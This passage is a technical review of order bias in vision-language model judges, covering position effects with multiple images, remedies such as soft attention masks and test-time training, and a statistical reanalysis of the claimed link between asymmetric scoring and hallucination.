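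These percentages are not rates for swapping a single pair, because many of the questions involve more than two images, the comparison is between the best and worst of several runs, and the figures include any random variation between calls.

The researchers tested which positions caused errors by giving models 5 to 20 unrelated pictures and asking the same question about each, such as how many cats it showed. In sets of ten, OpenFlamingo, another open model, answered correctly for 51.8% of the first pictures and 59.7% of the last. This gap grew from 8 points to 13 in sets of 20. GPT-4o did well on pictures at both ends and worse on those in the middle, which doesn't predict which of two pictures it would favour.

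The direction of the bias also varies between models, so it is unsafe to assume that every VLM favours the first picture or that every VLM favours the second. *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks* (2026) found that recent models that reason before answering attend more to earlier images, whether or not those images matter to the task. *More Images, More Problems?* (2026) suggests that one-way attention may pass mistakes about earlier images on to later ones, which would put later images at a disadvantage.

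Tian and colleagues next tried two replacements for the one-way attention between images. One let each image attend only to itself, and the other let all the images attend to each other. Both made accuracy more even across positions, which is good evidence that one-way attention is a major cause of the bias. Both also lowered accuracy, especially the version that isolated the images, probably because the models had not been trained with either kind of attention.

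Their remedy, SoFt Attention or SoFA, is a compromise between the one-way and two-way masks:

M = (1 − σ) M(one-way) + σ M(two-way).

At σ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at σ = 1 the images can fully attend to each other. In the toy model, σ = 0.5 would change the 60/40 mixture to 55/45. The method needs no retraining. It applies the mixed mask in every second layer and uses 32 examples from each task to choose σ.

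Across five open models and four benchmarks, SoFA reduced the average share of answers that differed between the best and worst runs from 31% to 10%. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, Idefics2 had the largest drop, from 41.6% to 12.4%. Accuracy on complete benchmarks also rose by 2 to 3 points on average.

The results for one benchmark, Mantis-Eval, deserve less weight. Tian and colleagues used all of its questions because they thought most did not depend on image position, but Paruchuri and colleagues had to exclude most of those they screened. If a question is about position, a model that never changes its answer when the images are reordered may be wrong. Leaving Mantis-Eval out barely changes the averages, which still fall from 31% to 10%.

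The best value of σ depends on the task. These are the average accuracies of the five models on a test of image pairs and a test of video:

| σ | Image pairs (NLVR2) | Video (MVBench) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.8% | 34.9% |
| 0.25 | 85.4% | 37.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.3% | 36.6% |
| 0.75 | 86.8% | 35.1% |
| 1 | 85.4% | 34.2% |

Image pairs benefit from more two-way attention because their order seldom matters, whereas video frames have a real sequence. For the same reason, the researchers left the position encodings alone, which may be one reason some inconsistency remains. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a newer method that combines shared positions with additional training. All such methods require access to the model itself, so customers of a commercial service cannot apply them.

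### Putting the image before or after the text

Swapping an image and a text creates a different imbalance, because the model can use the first item to interpret the second but not the reverse. If the text comes first, for example, the model processes it without information from the image. PairBench makes this swap in its image-text pairs, each of which consists of a photograph and its caption.

In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, Gupta and Gandelsman (2026) measured the effect of order with an image and a multiple-choice question. They tested three open models on MMStar, whose questions require looking at the picture; RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes; and AI2D, which uses diagrams. The last column of the table shows the effect of their remedy.

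| Model | Test | Image first | Question first | Question first, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | MMStar | 61.6% | 35.5% | 61.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | RealWorldQA | 61.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | AI2D | 83.6% | 64.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar | 62.1% | 45.3% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RealWorldQA | 67.8% | 60.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AI2D | 84.5% | 69.3% | 82.3% |
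| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMStar | 63.9% | 44.9% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RealWorldQA | 71.6% | 65.5% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AI2D | 88.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |

Putting the image first raised scores every time, by 6 to 26 points, which agrees with Zhang's finding that accuracy fell as the image moved towards the end of the prompt. Order had a particularly large effect on InternVL2-8B's MMStar score, which was 29.2% without an image. Adding the image raised that score by 32 points when it came before the question but only 6 when it came after.

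One-way attention explains why the two orders give different results, but not why putting the image first works better. One could equally expect a model to process the image better when the question comes first. A plausible explanation is that the image mostly came first in the training data.

#### Locating the failure

Gupta and Gandelsman used activation patching to find where in the model the two orders diverge. They ran each question with the image first and again with the question first. At a chosen layer, they copied the last token's internal state from the image-first run into the question-first run, then let the question-first run continue. If the answer became correct, the copied state contained what the question-first run lacked.

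They looked in particular at questions that InternVL2-8B had answered correctly only when the image came first, including 487 from MMStar. Copying the state before layer 17 rarely helped, but the share of corrected answers rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and then levelled off. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar pattern.

The researchers conclude that the failure is concentrated in the middle layers. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they copied only the last token. In the early layers, that token may not yet contain useful information from the image, so copying it would have little effect wherever the fault began. The sharp rise shows where the information needed for the answer reaches the last token, but that information could have been damaged earlier, in the question or image tokens.

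#### Training towards the better order

The remedy, test-time training, adjusts the model separately for each question. It does not need the correct answer:

1. Run the question in both orders and record the probability the model gives each answer option.
2. Treat the image-first probabilities as the target.
3. Adjust the weights in a few middle layers so that the question-first probabilities move towards the target.
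4. Repeat the first three steps three to five times in all, recalculating the target each time.
5. Record the answer and restore the original weights before the next question.

The quantity that step 3 reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) is the image-first probability of option v and q(v) is the question-first probability. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. For two options with image-first probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and question-first probabilities of 0.5 each, D is 0.19.

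For InternVL2-8B on MMStar, this raised question-first accuracy from 35.5% to 61.5% and image-first accuracy from 61.6% to 62.3%. Pulling the two orders towards each other instead of towards the better one raised question-first accuracy to only 45.3%, and keeping the original target throughout raised it to only 43.9%.

The choice of layers mattered much less. On MMStar, training any group of layers the researchers tried, from layers 5–9 to layers 20–24, recovered more than 25 points. This is another reason to doubt that the failure is confined to one narrow part of the model.

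The practical benefit is small when the user controls the prompt. Putting the image first gives InternVL2-8B 61.6% on MMStar, with one call and no training, compared with 61.5% for the repaired question-first version. Test-time training is also hard to apply to two pictures, because neither order is known to be better and there is no obvious target. Gupta and Gandelsman tested it only on multiple-choice questions and one small captioning test.

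Letting the model reason before it answers also narrows the gap. On MMStar, putting the question first lowered the score of Qwen3-VL-8B's non-reasoning version by 19.0 points and that of its reasoning version by 7.2 points. On RealWorldQA, the gap narrowed only from 6.1 points to 5.0.

### Remedies that leave the model alone

Most users of VLM judges can only change the prompt, the number of calls and how they use the answers, or replace the VLM with an image encoder.

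| Remedy | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average both orders | Two calls per pair | Blends a wrong score into the result |
| Keep only verdicts that agree | Two calls per pair, and no verdict on some pairs | Keeps errors made in both orders |
| Change the prompt | Usually one longer call | Often has no effect or makes flips more common |
| Compare images with an encoder | One encoding per picture | Cannot follow most instructions |

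#### Averaging both orders

With similarity scores, the usual remedy is to ask in both orders and take the mean:

m(a,b) = [s(a,b) + s(b,a)] / 2.

Swapping a and b only changes the order in which the two scores are added, so their average m is the same either way, m(a,b) = m(b,a), for any judge, however bad. If d is half the gap between the two scores, the scores are m + d and m − d. Averaging them removes d but does not correct any error in m.

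The first judge in this table is invented. It scores a point too high when the original picture comes first and a point too low when it comes second. The other two rows show real failures from PairBench.

| Judge and pair | One order | Other order | Average | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge, edited photograph | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, sandwich and recoloured copy | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 10 |
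| InternVL2.5-8B, two unrelated pictures | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Averaging works perfectly for the invented judge because its errors in the two orders cancel out. GPT-4o's score was too low in both orders, so the average is also too low. InternVL2.5-8B's score was right in one order, but its justification for the other score cited non-existent parrots, and averaging the two makes the result less accurate than the right score alone.

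The average of the scores from the two orders never has a larger error than the mean of their separate errors, so averaging is a sensible choice when nobody knows which order is better. It also reduces random variation. Two calls in the same order would reduce that variation equally but leave the effect of order in place.

A user should keep the gap between the two scores as well as their average. Gemini-1.5-Pro's scores of 10 and 1 for a sandwich and its recoloured copy average 5.5, as do GPT-4o's 8 and 3. But Gemini had mistaken the recoloured sandwich for a mould, while GPT-4o had recognised both pictures. A gap of 9 points is a reason to check the pair, and it is not visible from the average alone.

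Symmetry achieved by averaging is therefore not evidence of whether a judge hallucinates. A judge that invents objects in half its answers would get a relaxed symmetry score of 100% after averaging, and so would one that never invents anything. Any test of a link between symmetry and hallucination has to use the original scores.

Averaging also works for preferences if the judge gives probabilities. Suppose the probability that item a is better is 90% when a comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 60%, a weak preference, so the user might send the pair to a stronger judge.

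*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on written answers. JEV, a cheap service that returns probabilities instead of text, judged each pair in both orders, and the system passed uncertain cases to GPT-6. It passed on 31% of the 1,610 pairs. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. JEV's preference changed with the order on 95 pairs, and a confidence below 0.9 identified all but three of them.

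The saving depends on how hard the questions are. On two new sets of harder questions, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to pass 74% of the pairs on, and saved only a quarter of the cost. Confidence was also a less reliable guide when the worse answer was written more elaborately. None of these tests involved images, and FACET-PROBE's results suggest that a VLM's stated confidence may be less helpful.

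#### Keeping only verdicts that agree

Under a stricter rule, a preference counts only if the judge chooses the same item in both orders. Huang and colleagues applied this rule to their five judges of edited images. "Decided" is the share of pairs for which the judge named a winner, and "agreement" is the judge's agreement with people on those pairs.

| Judge | Decided, one order | Decided, both orders agree | Agreement, one order | Agreement, both orders agree |
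|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 76.7% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% | 79.4% | 87.8% | 92.8% |
| VIEScore on GPT-4o | 94.3% | 63.5% | 72.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.1% | 31.1% | 49.9% | 36.7% |

Four of the judges agreed with people more often under the rule, but it only removes verdicts without correcting any, and many of those it removed were right. GPT-5.5's decided share fell by 11.9 points, and the figures imply that about 54% of the verdicts it lost had matched the human preference. Discarding them makes sense if a person or a better judge can decide those pairs instead. If every pair needs an answer, the rule leaves those pairs still to be decided.

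A verdict can stay the same in both orders and still be wrong. Most of Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts changed with the order, and of the roughly 136 that did not, only 36.7% were right, which is too far below 50% to be easily explained by chance. When this judge was not choosing by position, it tended to prefer the edit that people had rejected. A user would discover this only by checking some of the consistent verdicts against human ones.

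A more lenient rule also accepts a winner if the judge picks it in one order and calls a tie in the other. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, this rule decided 85.2% of pairs with 89.3% agreement, both higher than with a single call. For GPT-5.5, it decided 87.0% of pairs with 88.4% agreement and recovered about half of the verdicts lost under the strict rule.

In FACET-PROBE, the gains were smaller. Paruchuri and colleagues compared several rules across 26 combinations of model, dataset and type of reordering:

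| Rule | Calls | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a single answer | 1 | 62.9% |
| Answer only if two calls agree | 2 | 64.8% of the answers given |
| Take the majority of three | 3 | 64.8% |
| Take the majority of six | 6 | 64.0% |

The two-call rule gave no answer on about a fifth of the items. Taking the majority of three calls had the same average accuracy and answered every item, but required one more call. With two pictures, the third call has to repeat one of the orders, which then gets two of the three votes. Using a different judge to break ties avoids this.

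Two calls also miss some unstable items. In the text tests, they detected 47% to 80% of the items whose answers changed across six orders.

#### Changing the prompt

In Paruchuri and colleagues' tests on five models, the simplest remedy, a short note telling the model to ignore the order, raised the flip rate by 2 points on average. The rate rose by 4 to 6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and one of the MedGemma models.

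A more elaborate prompt asked the model to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. If the rewritten versions are the same, the original order should no longer matter. This helped in one text test but not in a test of mathematical questions with pictures:

| Model and test | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medical text | 30% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medical text | 26% | 30% |
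| Gemini 3.1 Pro, visual mathematics | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, visual mathematics | 35% | 35% |

Each result comes from only 50 or 100 items. The visual mathematics test also reordered the answer options, not the pictures, so it doesn't show whether such a prompt would help when two images are swapped. Applying the idea to images is difficult because the model has to describe the pictures before it can standardise the descriptions. If order affects how it processes the pictures, the descriptions will already contain the error.

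Combining remedies can raise the flip rate. When the researchers added a further step that reconciled several answers, Pro's flip rate on the medical text rose from 18% back to 29%, and Flash's rose from 30% to 40%.

More reasoning helped on difficult text. Raising Pro's reasoning allowance from about 1,000 tokens to 24,000 cut its flip rate on the medical questions from 41% to 28%, but the rate on the easier MMLU-Pro questions stayed near 11%. A user trying a prompt change should run the swap test with and without it on the actual task, because none of these effects carried over reliably from one model or dataset to another.

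#### Using an image encoder

A VLM may be unnecessary for simple comparisons of pictures. Feizi and colleagues tested two families of image encoder, DINOv2 and CLIP, on PairBench's COCO and ImageNet-100 pairs. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which does not depend on order, then converted it to a scale of 1 to 10 and rounded it.

An encoder cannot process an instruction to ignore blur, so the researchers approximated one by making five versions of each picture with random amounts of blur, encoding them and averaging the results. The same method worked for the other edits. To keep the scores symmetric, the tester should calculate this average once per picture and reuse it, because new random versions would give slightly different numbers.

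On MMScore, PairBench's accuracy measure, the encoders usually beat the open VLMs and were comparable to the commercial ones, except on colour changes. The VLMs dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Encoders also fail on some finer distinctions, as CLIP's poor result in *Are VLM Identity Judgments Logically Consistent?* showed.

Averaging edited versions of an image works only when software can produce the edit. Software can blur a photograph, but it cannot easily put the same two objects in every possible arrangement, so an encoder has no comparable way to ignore position. The method also cannot handle a request such as "compare the furniture but ignore the people".

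Using an encoder saves the most computation on big collections. Comparing every pair among 1,000 photographs in both orders would take 999,000 calls to a VLM. An encoder needs 1,000 encodings, or 5,000 with five versions of each photograph, and comparing the encodings takes little computation. An online shop looking for duplicate listings could use an encoder to find likely matches, then ask a VLM about only those pairs, in both orders.

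## The correlation between symmetry and HallusionBench

Feizi and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.43 between 1-RelaxSym and HallusionBench scores, which is the main evidence that less symmetric models hallucinate more. How to interpret it depends on what HallusionBench measures and whether 23 models are enough to distinguish a link with hallucination from chance or general ability.

### What HallusionBench measures

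For *HallusionBench*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images. They found 165 of the images online and had people edit these to make the other 181, often changing the correct answer. The edits are meant to catch models that answer from memory instead of looking. For example, one edited map swaps Delaware and Arizona. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, still answered that Delaware is farthest north, as it had without a map.

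| Type of question | Example | No image | Original image | Edited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the image | "Is the right orange circle the same size as the left orange circle?" | 0 | 277 | 314 |
| Answerable from general knowledge | "Is New Mexico state larger than Texas state?" | 178 | 170 | 190 |

A wrong answer on this benchmark is not always a hallucination. Of the 951 questions that come with an image, about half concern mathematics, charts, tables, maps or printed text. A model can read every bar in a chart correctly and still make a mistake comparing them.

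Guan and colleagues sorted the failures into "language hallucination", in which the model relies on memory or assumption, and "visual illusion", in which it misreads the image. For GPT-4V, 22% of failures were language hallucination, 46% were visual illusion, and the remaining 32% were mixed or uncertain. But the sorting uses only the pattern of right, wrong and uncertain answers to related questions, so an arithmetic error could count as a visual illusion. Because its questions are yes-or-no, the benchmark also cannot measure how often a model invents objects when it describes a picture freely.

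### Does the score reward consistency?

If HallusionBench gave extra credit for consistent answers, some correlation with symmetry would be built in. Guan and colleagues define three accuracies, and two of them do give such credit:

- **aAcc** is the share of all questions the model answers correctly.
- **fAcc** is the share of images for which it answers every question correctly.
- **qAcc** is the share of questions it answers correctly for every version of the image.

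Suppose a test has ten questions, each asked about an original image and an edited one, and a model gets 16 of the 20 answers right. Its aAcc is 80%. Its qAcc is also 80% if the four errors fall on two questions, but 60% if they fall on four. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, therefore describes HallusionBench's contradictory pairs as a test of consistency.

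Symmetry is a different kind of consistency from the one qAcc measures. A swap test requires the verdict to stay the same when only the order of the items changes, whereas qAcc often requires the answer to change because the picture has. A model that always answers "yes" is perfectly symmetric on same-or-different questions, but its qAcc is zero wherever the edit reverses the correct answer. LLaVA-1.5 had a milder bias towards "yes", which made up three-quarters of its wrong answers. Its aAcc of 46.9% was slightly above the 46.0% for random guessing, but its qAcc of 10.6% was below the 15.6% for guessing.

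HallusionBench includes 170 questions about sequences of video frames, some of them reversed so that a car that was parking appears to leave. GPT-4V could not tell the two directions apart. A model that ignored order would do well on a swap test but badly on these questions, which would weaken the correlation.

Other features would strengthen the correlation. Some HallusionBench images come with a set of logically connected questions, such as whether the left segment is longer than, shorter than or equal to the right one. A model that favours one side may contradict itself on these questions and also give asymmetric scores in PairBench. Random variation also lowers both scores. For example, a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each version of a question correctly will get both versions right only 81% of the time.

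#### The leaderboard's version

Feizi and colleagues took their HallusionBench scores from the OpenVLM leaderboard, a public ranking, rather than running the benchmark themselves. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the leaderboard's software. AIMS's *HallusionBench* page, a Stanford University archive of answers from the leaderboard's records, contains 951 items, which equals the benchmark's 1,129 questions minus the 178 without an image. The leaderboard therefore apparently leaves out those 178, which makes its score a better measure of errors about images.

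Users of the leaderboard generally take its single HallusionBench figure to be the mean of aAcc, fAcc and qAcc. If so, two of the three measures in the score reward consistency. Other publications use the same name for a different score. *DreamRealm* (2026), for example, reports only aAcc on all 1,129 questions, so its figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

Changing the accuracy measure probably wouldn't reorder the models completely. In Guan and colleagues' results for 15 models from 2024 or earlier, the rankings by aAcc and qAcc have a Spearman correlation of about 0.84. Recalculating PairBench's 0.43 correlation using only aAcc would show how much of it depends on the credit for consistency.

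### PairBench's eight correlations

Feizi and colleagues used every benchmark that had leaderboard scores for all 23 models. The table gives each benchmark's correlation with 1-RelaxSym and with MMScore, which is PairBench's accuracy measure.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 1-RelaxSym | MMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | Hallucination and illusion | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| MMMU | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.35 | 0.89 |
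| MM-Vet | Open-ended questions combining several skills | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| AI2D | Diagrams | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| MMBench | All-round ability | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| MMStar | Questions that require the image | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 0.10 | 0.50 |

These figures come from the February 2025 version, subtitled *A Systematic Framework for Selecting Reliable Judge VLMs*. A revision followed in May 2025, so anyone citing the 0.43 should name the version and check the number against the later one. In the February version, Feizi and colleagues present the correlations as evidence that PairBench can be a cheap substitute for larger benchmarks. They do not single out hallucination when discussing the table, and they describe all the correlations as high, which fits the MMScore column but not correlations of 0.10 and 0.11.

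The best argument for a link is that the MMScore and symmetry columns rank the benchmarks differently. MMScore correlates most strongly with MMMU, and HallusionBench comes only sixth of the eight. Symmetry correlates most strongly with HallusionBench, at 0.43, compared with an average of 0.23 for the other seven. If symmetry were a weaker measure of the same ability as MMScore, we would expect the two columns to rank the benchmarks in roughly the same order.

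A plausible explanation for the correlation is that models that answer from habit instead of looking closely are misled both by edited maps and by which picture comes first. If so, symmetry should have little to do with mathematical skill or reading printed text, which is consistent with its low correlations with MathVista and OCRBench.

But two other PairBench measures also correlate positively with HallusionBench. The correlation is 0.39 for controllability, which measures whether a model does equally well when told to ignore an edit and when told to count it, and 0.31 for smoothness, the variety of a model's scores. Nobody has proposed smoothness as a warning sign of hallucination, so a moderate positive correlation with HallusionBench does little to distinguish symmetry from the other measures.

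### Could it be chance?

The calculations from here on are not Feizi and colleagues' own. They start from the published correlations, which are rounded to two decimal places.

A standard way to find the uncertainty of a correlation r is Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which makes the sampling error approximately normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here r = 0.43 gives z = 0.46, and n = 23 gives a standard error of 0.22. The 95% interval for z is 0.46 ± 1.96 × 0.22, or about 0.02 to 0.90. Converting back gives a range of 0.02 to 0.72 for the correlation. The method is only approximate for Spearman correlations, so the lower end is effectively zero. The data are compatible with almost no relationship and with a strong one.

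The correlation's p-value is about 0.04, meaning that if symmetry and HallusionBench scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 4% of the time. This is just below the usual 5% threshold, but that threshold is appropriate only if HallusionBench was the one benchmark of interest from the start.

#### Eight chances to find something

If people noticed HallusionBench because it had the highest of eight correlations, its p-value has to be corrected for the other seven. If the eight benchmarks were independent and none had a real relationship with symmetry, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.04 would be 1 − 0.96⁸ = 28%. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, gives 0.32. The correlation would have to be about 0.55 to pass the 5% threshold after this correction.

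Both figures are somewhat too pessimistic because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so there are effectively fewer than eight independent tests. Someone who had predicted a link with hallucination before seeing the table would not need the correction.

Symmetry is specially related to HallusionBench only if the gaps between benchmarks are also more than chance. HallusionBench's correlation of 0.43 is only slightly higher than MMMU's 0.35. If HallusionBench and MMMU scores correlate at 0.8, which is a guess, Williams's test for two correlations that share a variable gives a p-value of about 0.5. On the same assumption, the gaps from MathVista and OCRBench have p-values of about 0.01, but these are the two widest gaps of seven. So there is some evidence that symmetry is more closely related to HallusionBench than to mathematics or reading text, but no evidence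 that the same is true for general knowledge.

#### Twenty-three models, nine families

The interval also assumes that the 23 models are independent, but many are versions of one another:

| Family | Models tested |
|---|---|
| InternVL2 and InternVL2.5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, including GPT-4o-mini | 4 |
| Molmo | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 2 |
| Chameleon, LLaVA-OneVision, Phi-3.5-vision and Pixtral | 1 each |

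Three of the GPT-4o models are releases from different months of 2024. Related models share training data and design, so if one InternVL model happens to be both asymmetric and prone to hallucination, other InternVL models may be too. The table below shows the result if the 23 models are counted as a smaller number of independent models.

| Equivalent independent models | 95% interval | p-value |
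|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.02 to 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 15 | −0.11 to 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 10 | −0.27 to 0.83 | 0.21 |

The effective number of independent models is unknown. It is probably more than nine, since models in the same family can differ in symmetry as much as InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B do. But even a modest loss of independence raises the correlation's p-value above 0.05.

The symmetry scores also include the automatic full marks on image-text pairs, which 10 of the 23 models received: Phi-3.5-vision, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and all eight InternVL models. Removing those marks would change some of the ranks and could raise or lower the correlation.

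### Could it be general ability?

Even if the correlation is real, general ability could explain it, since stronger models could be both more symmetric and less prone to hallucination. This is a natural explanation because FACET-PROBE reports a rank correlation of about −0.95 between ability and flip rate. Duan and colleagues also include HallusionBench in the leaderboard's average of eight benchmarks, which they use as an indicator of general capability.

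Among the ten models with the highest averages over the eight benchmarks in September 2025, HallusionBench scores have a Spearman correlation of about 0.70 with the average of the other seven. This is a strong correlation for models whose overall averages ranged only from 77.8 to 82.2.

#### Holding accuracy constant

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two things are related among models of equal ability. Let S be symmetry, H the HallusionBench score and M the MMScore, which here stands in for general ability. The partial correlation is

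r(S,H | M) = [r(S,H) − r(S,M) × r(H,M)] / √[(1 − r(S,M)²)(1 − r(H,M)²)].

PairBench's table supplies r(S,H) = 0.43 and r(H,M) = 0.75. It doesn't include r(S,M), the correlation between symmetry and MMScore, so the result depends on what we assume:

| Correlation between symmetry and MMScore | Remaining correlation between symmetry and HallusionBench |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.35 | 0.27 |
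| 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.64 | −0.10 |

The remaining correlation falls to zero when r(S,M) reaches 0.43 / 0.75 = 0.57, because the numerator is then zero. With 23 models, the remaining correlation must exceed about 0.42 to be significant at the 5% level, which requires r(S,M) to be below about 0.21.

Across the ten leading models in Feizi and colleagues' summary, which gives both scores, the correlation is 0.64. Taken at face value, this would eliminate the link with hallucination, but a correlation from ten models is very imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.90. It is also sensitive to individual models, rising to 0.85 without Phi-3.5-vision, whose nearly constant scores made it symmetric but inaccurate. If Phi-3.5-vision is kept but the automatic full marks are excluded from the averages of the four models that got them, the correlation rises to 0.78.

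The ten models are also a selected group. The other 13 include Chameleon-7B and MolmoE-1B, whose MMScores are close to zero on almost every dataset. If such a model gives every pair the same score, it is inaccurate but symmetric, which lowers the correlation between symmetry and MMScore. A model that mostly gives invalid answers, which RelaxSym counts as asymmetric, raises the correlation.

#### Clues from the other benchmarks

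The rest of PairBench's table limits r(S,M) across all 23 models, because any two correlations among three quantities restrict the third. For example, two quantities that are both closely related to a third must also be related to each other. MMScore correlates 0.89 with MMMU and symmetry correlates 0.35 with it, so r(S,M) must lie between about −0.12 and 0.74. That range includes 0.57, so ability could explain the whole link, but it also includes values that would leave much of the link unexplained.

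The benchmark correlations allow a guess at r(S,M) within the range. If general ability, as measured by MMScore, were the only thing connecting symmetry to the benchmarks, each benchmark's correlation with symmetry would equal r(S,M) times its correlation with MMScore. With r(S,M) at 0.64, the figure from the ten leading models, the prediction for MMMU would be 0.64 × 0.89 = 0.57, far above the actual 0.35. The predictions for the other seven benchmarks would also be too high. The value of r(S,M) that best fits all eight is about 0.35. This suggests that 0.64 is too high for the full set of models, and that the remaining correlation between symmetry and HallusionBench is closer to 0.27 than to zero.

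Using MMMU as the measure of ability gives a similar answer without needing r(S,M). This calculation depends instead on the correlation between HallusionBench and MMMU, which is unknown, but for any value from 0.6 to 0.9, the remaining correlation between symmetry and HallusionBench is between 0.27 and 0.29. Its p-value is about 0.2, before adjusting for related models or the choice among eight benchmarks.

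General ability probably accounts for a good part of the 0.43 correlation, but not clearly for all of it. With 23 models, the remainder is too small to distinguish from zero. Even a real remainder would not have to involve hallucination. MMMU and MMScore are imperfect measures of ability, so holding either constant removes only some of the influence of ability. HallusionBench's credit for consistent answers could also contribute, as could the ability to follow instructions. A model that often ignores the required format will lose marks for symmetry in PairBench and may also give unclear answers in HallusionBench. The leaderboard's software reduces the problem of unclear answers by using a language model to interpret those that don't match the expected yes or no.

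A study would need many more models, about 105 independent ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.27. The HallusionBench answers may already exist, because AIMS lists 253 subjects in its record of them, though many are likely to be related. Researchers would still have to run the swap test, with its repeat-query control, on those models.

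## Whether asymmetry and hallucination occur together

The correlation of 0.43 is calculated across whole models, so it cannot show whether hallucinations occur in the same answers as asymmetric verdicts. A few answers from PairBench can be checked for this. PairBench prompts models to give a reason with every score, and Feizi and colleagues print the reasons that six models gave for one pair each, in both orders.

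### Six asymmetric verdicts

| Model | Pair | Score, original order | Score, reversed | Correct score | Likely source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Sandwich and recoloured copy | 10 | 1 | 10 | Misperception |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Spider web and parrots | 7 | 1 | 1 | Misperception |
| GPT-4o | Sandwich and recoloured copy | 8 | 3 | 10 | Shift of scale |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Photograph and blurred copy | 6 | 9 | 8 | Shift of scale |
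| Phi-3.5-vision | Bar scene and distorted copy | 1 | 10 | 8 | Task failure |
| Pixtral-12B | Two unrelated photographs | 8 | 2 | 1 | Unclear from the text |

In a misperception, the model gets the contents of a picture wrong in at least one order. In a shift of scale, it describes the pictures correctly in both orders but scores the same difference more harshly in one. In a task failure, it doesn't make the comparison it was asked to make.

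The clearest misperception is Gemini-1.5-Pro's. It mistook the purple copy for a mould only when that copy came first, and it still recognised the plain sandwich that followed. This fits the one-way attention found in most VLMs, but it is a single example with no repeat-query control.

InternVL2.5-8B's error is odder because the answer that wrongly placed parrots in both pictures went on to describe each picture correctly. The false claim counts as a hallucination, but the model had evidently identified what was in each picture.

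Qwen2-VL-7B didn't hallucinate in either order, and it noted a slight difference in sharpness both times. The prompt required equal sharpness, but the model applied this rule inconsistently, writing in one order that the pictures didn't fully meet the conditions and in the other that they did.

With the pictures in one order, Phi-3.5-vision's output described them as too distorted to compare. With the order swapped, its output included the claim that the distortion did not alter the image "in any way". Whether this claim is a hallucination depends on the definition. *ReactBench (2026)*, a benchmark of hallucinations sorted by cause, includes cases in which a model treats before-and-after images as nearly identical. A stricter definition would require the model to invent or misidentify something.

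Pixtral-12B described people and birds in both photographs when they were shown in one order, but reported no recognisable similarity when they were swapped. Without checking the photographs, we can't tell whether the first answer wrongly placed people and birds in both or the second missed a real similarity.

Between two and four of the six pairs involve a hallucination, depending on these decisions. Feizi and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate errors, so this count can't be used to estimate how often asymmetric verdicts contain a hallucination. They also print no reasons for symmetric verdicts, so the six pairs can't be compared with symmetric ones.

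### Coding a sample

A proper comparison needs a random sample of both symmetric and asymmetric verdicts. One way to code it is as follows:

1. Draw equal numbers of symmetric and asymmetric pairs from each type of pair and each strength of edit.
2. Show a coder one reason at a time with the two pictures in the order the model received them. Hide the score, the model's name and the reason from the other order.
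3. Split the reason into single claims, such as "the first picture shows a mould". Mark each claim as true, false or impossible to tell.
4. Record a hallucination if either reason contains a false claim about a picture. Record missed differences separately, so that readers can include or exclude cases like Phi-3.5-vision's.
5. For each asymmetric pair, put the two answers together and choose the main source of the gap: misperception, shift of scale or task failure.
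6. Have a second coder repeat the work independently, and report how often the two agree.

Hallucination and the source of the gap need separate codes because a false claim may not affect the score. If a model miscounts the basil leaves in a sandwich but lowers its score because of the colour, the answer contains a hallucination, but the gap is still a shift of scale.

Coders also need a rule for hedged claims. Gemini wrote that the purple picture "appears to be" a mould, which is only a guess. It then stated without hedging that the pictures showed entirely different objects, which is false.

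PairBench's score-first format also makes it unclear whether the hallucination led to the asymmetry. Gemini had already given a very low score of 1, and the mould may have been generated to justify that score. In that case, the asymmetry would have caused the hallucination. Asking for a description of each picture before the score would be more informative, although the description might change the score.

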